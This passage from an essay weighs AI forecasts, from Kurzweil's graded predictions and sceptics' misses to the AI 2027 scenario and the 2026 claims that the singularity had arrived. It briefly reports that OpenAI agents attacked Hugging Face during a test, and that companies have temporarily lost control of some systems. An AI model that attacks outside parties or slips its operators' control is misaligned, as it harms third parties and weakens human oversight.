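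None of these scores measures how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was far better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But nobody has a comparable list of predictions from an ordinary well-informed person of 1999. Many of the statements are also correlated because they depend on the same trends in computing. If the 172 statements were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the sampling error on a score of 42 percent would be about 11 percentage points instead of 4.

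The fall in Kurzweil's score from 42 percent for 2009 to 24 percent for 2019 is harder to dismiss, because Armstrong organised both gradings and used the same five-point scale. Forecasts tend to be less accurate for more distant dates. Some readers suspected that Kurzweil was right about the events but about ten years early. If so, the 2019 list should look much better in 2029. If he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, the list should look good only in 2039. Either way, his score will probably rise, because many of his predictions will stay true once they come true.

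Kurzweil has postponed at least one forecast by more years than had passed since he made it. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would add more than a year every year within ten years. Luu found that American life expectancy was growing by only about 0.2 years per year at the time. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for his forecast to 2029, which was then thirteen years away.

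### Were uses harder to predict than performance?

If uses are the hardest thing to forecast, Kurzweil should have predicted what machines could do more accurately than how people would use them. The volunteers' grades for his individual statements about 2019 only partly support this.

The volunteers agreed completely on only five statements, all about virtual presence. Everyone who graded these marked them false. One says that phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected through glasses or lenses. Another says that an artificial environment for the sense of touch is widely available and fully convincing, and others describe people using such technology for medical examinations and sex. Nobody had built equipment of that quality, so the predicted uses failed too, and these statements can't be used to judge forecasts of use separately from forecasts of performance.

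The two statements with the best grades were about society. One was that the human underclass would still be an issue, and the other was that people would try to protect their privacy with strong encryption while databases stored nearly everything they did. The privacy forecast was a real success, but the underclass forecast was that an old problem would continue, which is usually safer than predicting something new.

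Remote teaching and meetings are a better test, because the technology existed. Kurzweil predicted that both would mostly take place at a distance by 2019. Video calls had made this possible by then, as he expected, but people mostly preferred to meet in person. A few months later the pandemic sent classes and meetings online in much of the world. A volunteer who graded the predictions as of 2019 marked them false, and one reader objected that this was only because they named 2019 instead of 2020. Another replied that Kurzweil had described the normal state of affairs, whereas the move online was a temporary response to an emergency. The second reader is right, and most classes did return to classrooms.

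But Kurzweil also made large errors about performance. A commenter on the 2009 results thought his predictions about software were generally much better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and machine translation improved roughly as he expected, but the carbon-nanotube chips he predicted for 2019 were still far from being sold. He was nearly right that supercomputers would reach his estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in about 2010, as Japan's K computer passed it in late 2011. He expected personal machines to follow by about 2020, but a $1,500 Nvidia graphics card of that year could do only about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in the low-precision arithmetic suited to neural networks. That was enough to match Moravec's revised estimate for the brain, but about 70 times too slow to match Kurzweil's.

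His record therefore fits the claim that a use that needs a new device is harder to predict than the device itself, because the prediction fails if the device never arrives or if people don't want to use it that way. It doesn't show that uses are always harder to predict than performance.

### The sceptics' record

Cautious forecasters do well on percentages like these. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, and explained that Caplan mostly bets against other people's bold predictions. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet that no AI system would earn an A on at least five of six such exams before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on the first exam within three months.

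In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told *IEEE Spectrum* that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and that sheer processing power was not a pixie dust that solves every problem. He compared the singularity to jet-pack commuting and underwater cities, which futurists had promised in his childhood. Since he gave no date, nobody can mark his dismissal right or wrong. His remark about processing power looks weaker now, because AI companies have since made great progress by training fairly simple networks with far more computing power. But they also needed new designs and huge collections of text, so Pinker was right that power alone was not enough.

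Douglas Hofstadter, who questioned the "knee" of Kurzweil's curve in 2006, had guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. This famous guess proved wrong in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. In June 2022 Hofstadter published nonsensical answers from GPT-3 as evidence of how little it understood. A year later he told an interviewer that his beliefs about AI were collapsing. He had thought machines were very far from rivalling people, and now feared that they would soon surpass people. He had studied minds and machines for half a century and was reacting to abilities he had not expected, though his reversal does not prove that his fear is correct.

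The best numerical evidence of sceptics' errors comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely it was, among other things, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

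The Brier score measures the size of such an error. For a single event it is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On this question the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI models later achieved on several other tests, so the error was not isolated. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent results that the median expert on a newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

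The same 2022 tournament produced the estimate that Véliz preferred, a 0.38 percent chance of human extinction through AI. The forecasters' mistakes about AI's ability in mathematics weaken the argument that their records are a reason to trust that estimate. Those mistakes don't refute the estimate itself, because solving olympiad problems is very different from causing human extinction.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has long criticised AI hype, has made forecasts that can be checked, which sceptics often avoid doing. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual assessments of them. In many, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year. For instance, he expects no robot to seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful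 as a dog before 2048. Such a prediction can be proved wrong at any time before its date but can't be confirmed until then. When Kurzweil predicts that a machine will exist by 2029, by contrast, he can be proved right early but can be proved wrong only after 2029.

### How is AI 2027 doing?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is easier to grade than most forecasts because it describes events almost month by month. In the scenario, an AI system outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, AI then takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors called 2027 a likely year but thought the events could well come later.

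In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025. It estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. If that pace continued, the superhuman programmer, predicted for 23 months after publication, would instead arrive after about 35, around March 2028.

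The forecasters graded themselves, as Kurzweil did, but their grades are less flattering and include a number that critics can recalculate. The grades cover only the easy part of the scenario, the predictions for 2025, which mostly extend trends that were already visible. The dramatic events of 2027 depend on a feedback loop that had yet to start, so a forecaster could be nearly right about the first nine months and still be completely wrong about the loop.

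### Has the singularity already begun?

In the summer of 2026 several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* describes Sam Altman's version of the singularity as an inflection point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Elon Musk had made a similar announcement on X a few weeks earlier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said more cautiously in May that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, dismissed such talk as speculative and "made up".

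In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Musk has been saying much the same thing since 2017, and complains that none of these executives has defined "singularity". Marcus tries several definitions himself and finds that the present fits none of them. The next table covers four of his definitions and Altman's description of the singularity as part of one smooth exponential.

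| Meaning of "singularity" | What would show that it had come | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | A machine far surpasses the best people at every intellectual task | Not reached |
| Technology beyond human control | People try to shut the systems down and cannot | Not reached, though companies have lost control of some systems for a time |
| Kurzweil's merger with machines | Brain implants make people much more intelligent | Not reached |
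| Vinge's limit to prediction | Even careful forecasters cannot see past the near future | Marcus thinks not, but there is no agreed test |
| A smooth exponential without a tipping point | Nothing in particular | No observation could decide it |

Observation can settle the dispute under the first three definitions, and Marcus is right. But Altman describes a smooth exponential, which looks the same at every point. Someone could announce the singularity in 1996 or 2046 with equal justification, and no measurement would prove them wrong.

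Some of Marcus's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that employers are hiring again, partly because AI has proved costly and limited. This counts against the claim that existing systems can replace most workers. But firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so they might keep hiring even after a machine could do the work.

Marcus also denies that the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows that AI is beyond human control. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test. He notes that a person had started the test and that a physical barrier or the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. People have not permanently lost control of a system they can still shut off. Even so, the agents attacked another company without its consent, and precautions that would have stopped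 them offer little reassurance if companies don't take them.

Marcus has also made bold claims, such as in his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Language models improved enormously over the next four years, and many researchers consider the essay refuted. Marcus replies that the models are still unreliable in the ways he described. Because he named no date or level of performance that would prove him wrong, the argument continues, much like the one about Altman's singularity.

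Nick Bostrom thinks people may be unable to tell when they have crossed into the singularity. He compares it to falling past the event horizon of a black hole, where a traveller notices nothing even though they can no longer return. In physics, the horizon's position depends on everything that falls in later, so nobody nearby can locate it exactly at the time. If the comparison holds, only later historians could date the singularity, and executives who announce it now are guessing. But Bostrom also mentions things people can observe today. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and says AI systems still cannot keep learning from experience, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit on their first day.

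Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a forecast that people will be able to check. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and about 60 percent by the end of 2028. Outsiders would need access to a company's records to confirm that this had happened, and critics would still disagree about whether it amounted to a singularity.

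Bets avoid some of these quarrels, because both sides must agree on a test in advance. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges must each interview the machine and three humans for two hours apiece, and the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that in a much shorter test, judges who spent five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a person picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil has said that if a machine passed in 2033 he would lose the bet, but his vision would still be "essentially correct".

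In December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI systems would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needed about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average. In the summer of 2026, Marcus judged that AI systems could do at most two of the tasks.
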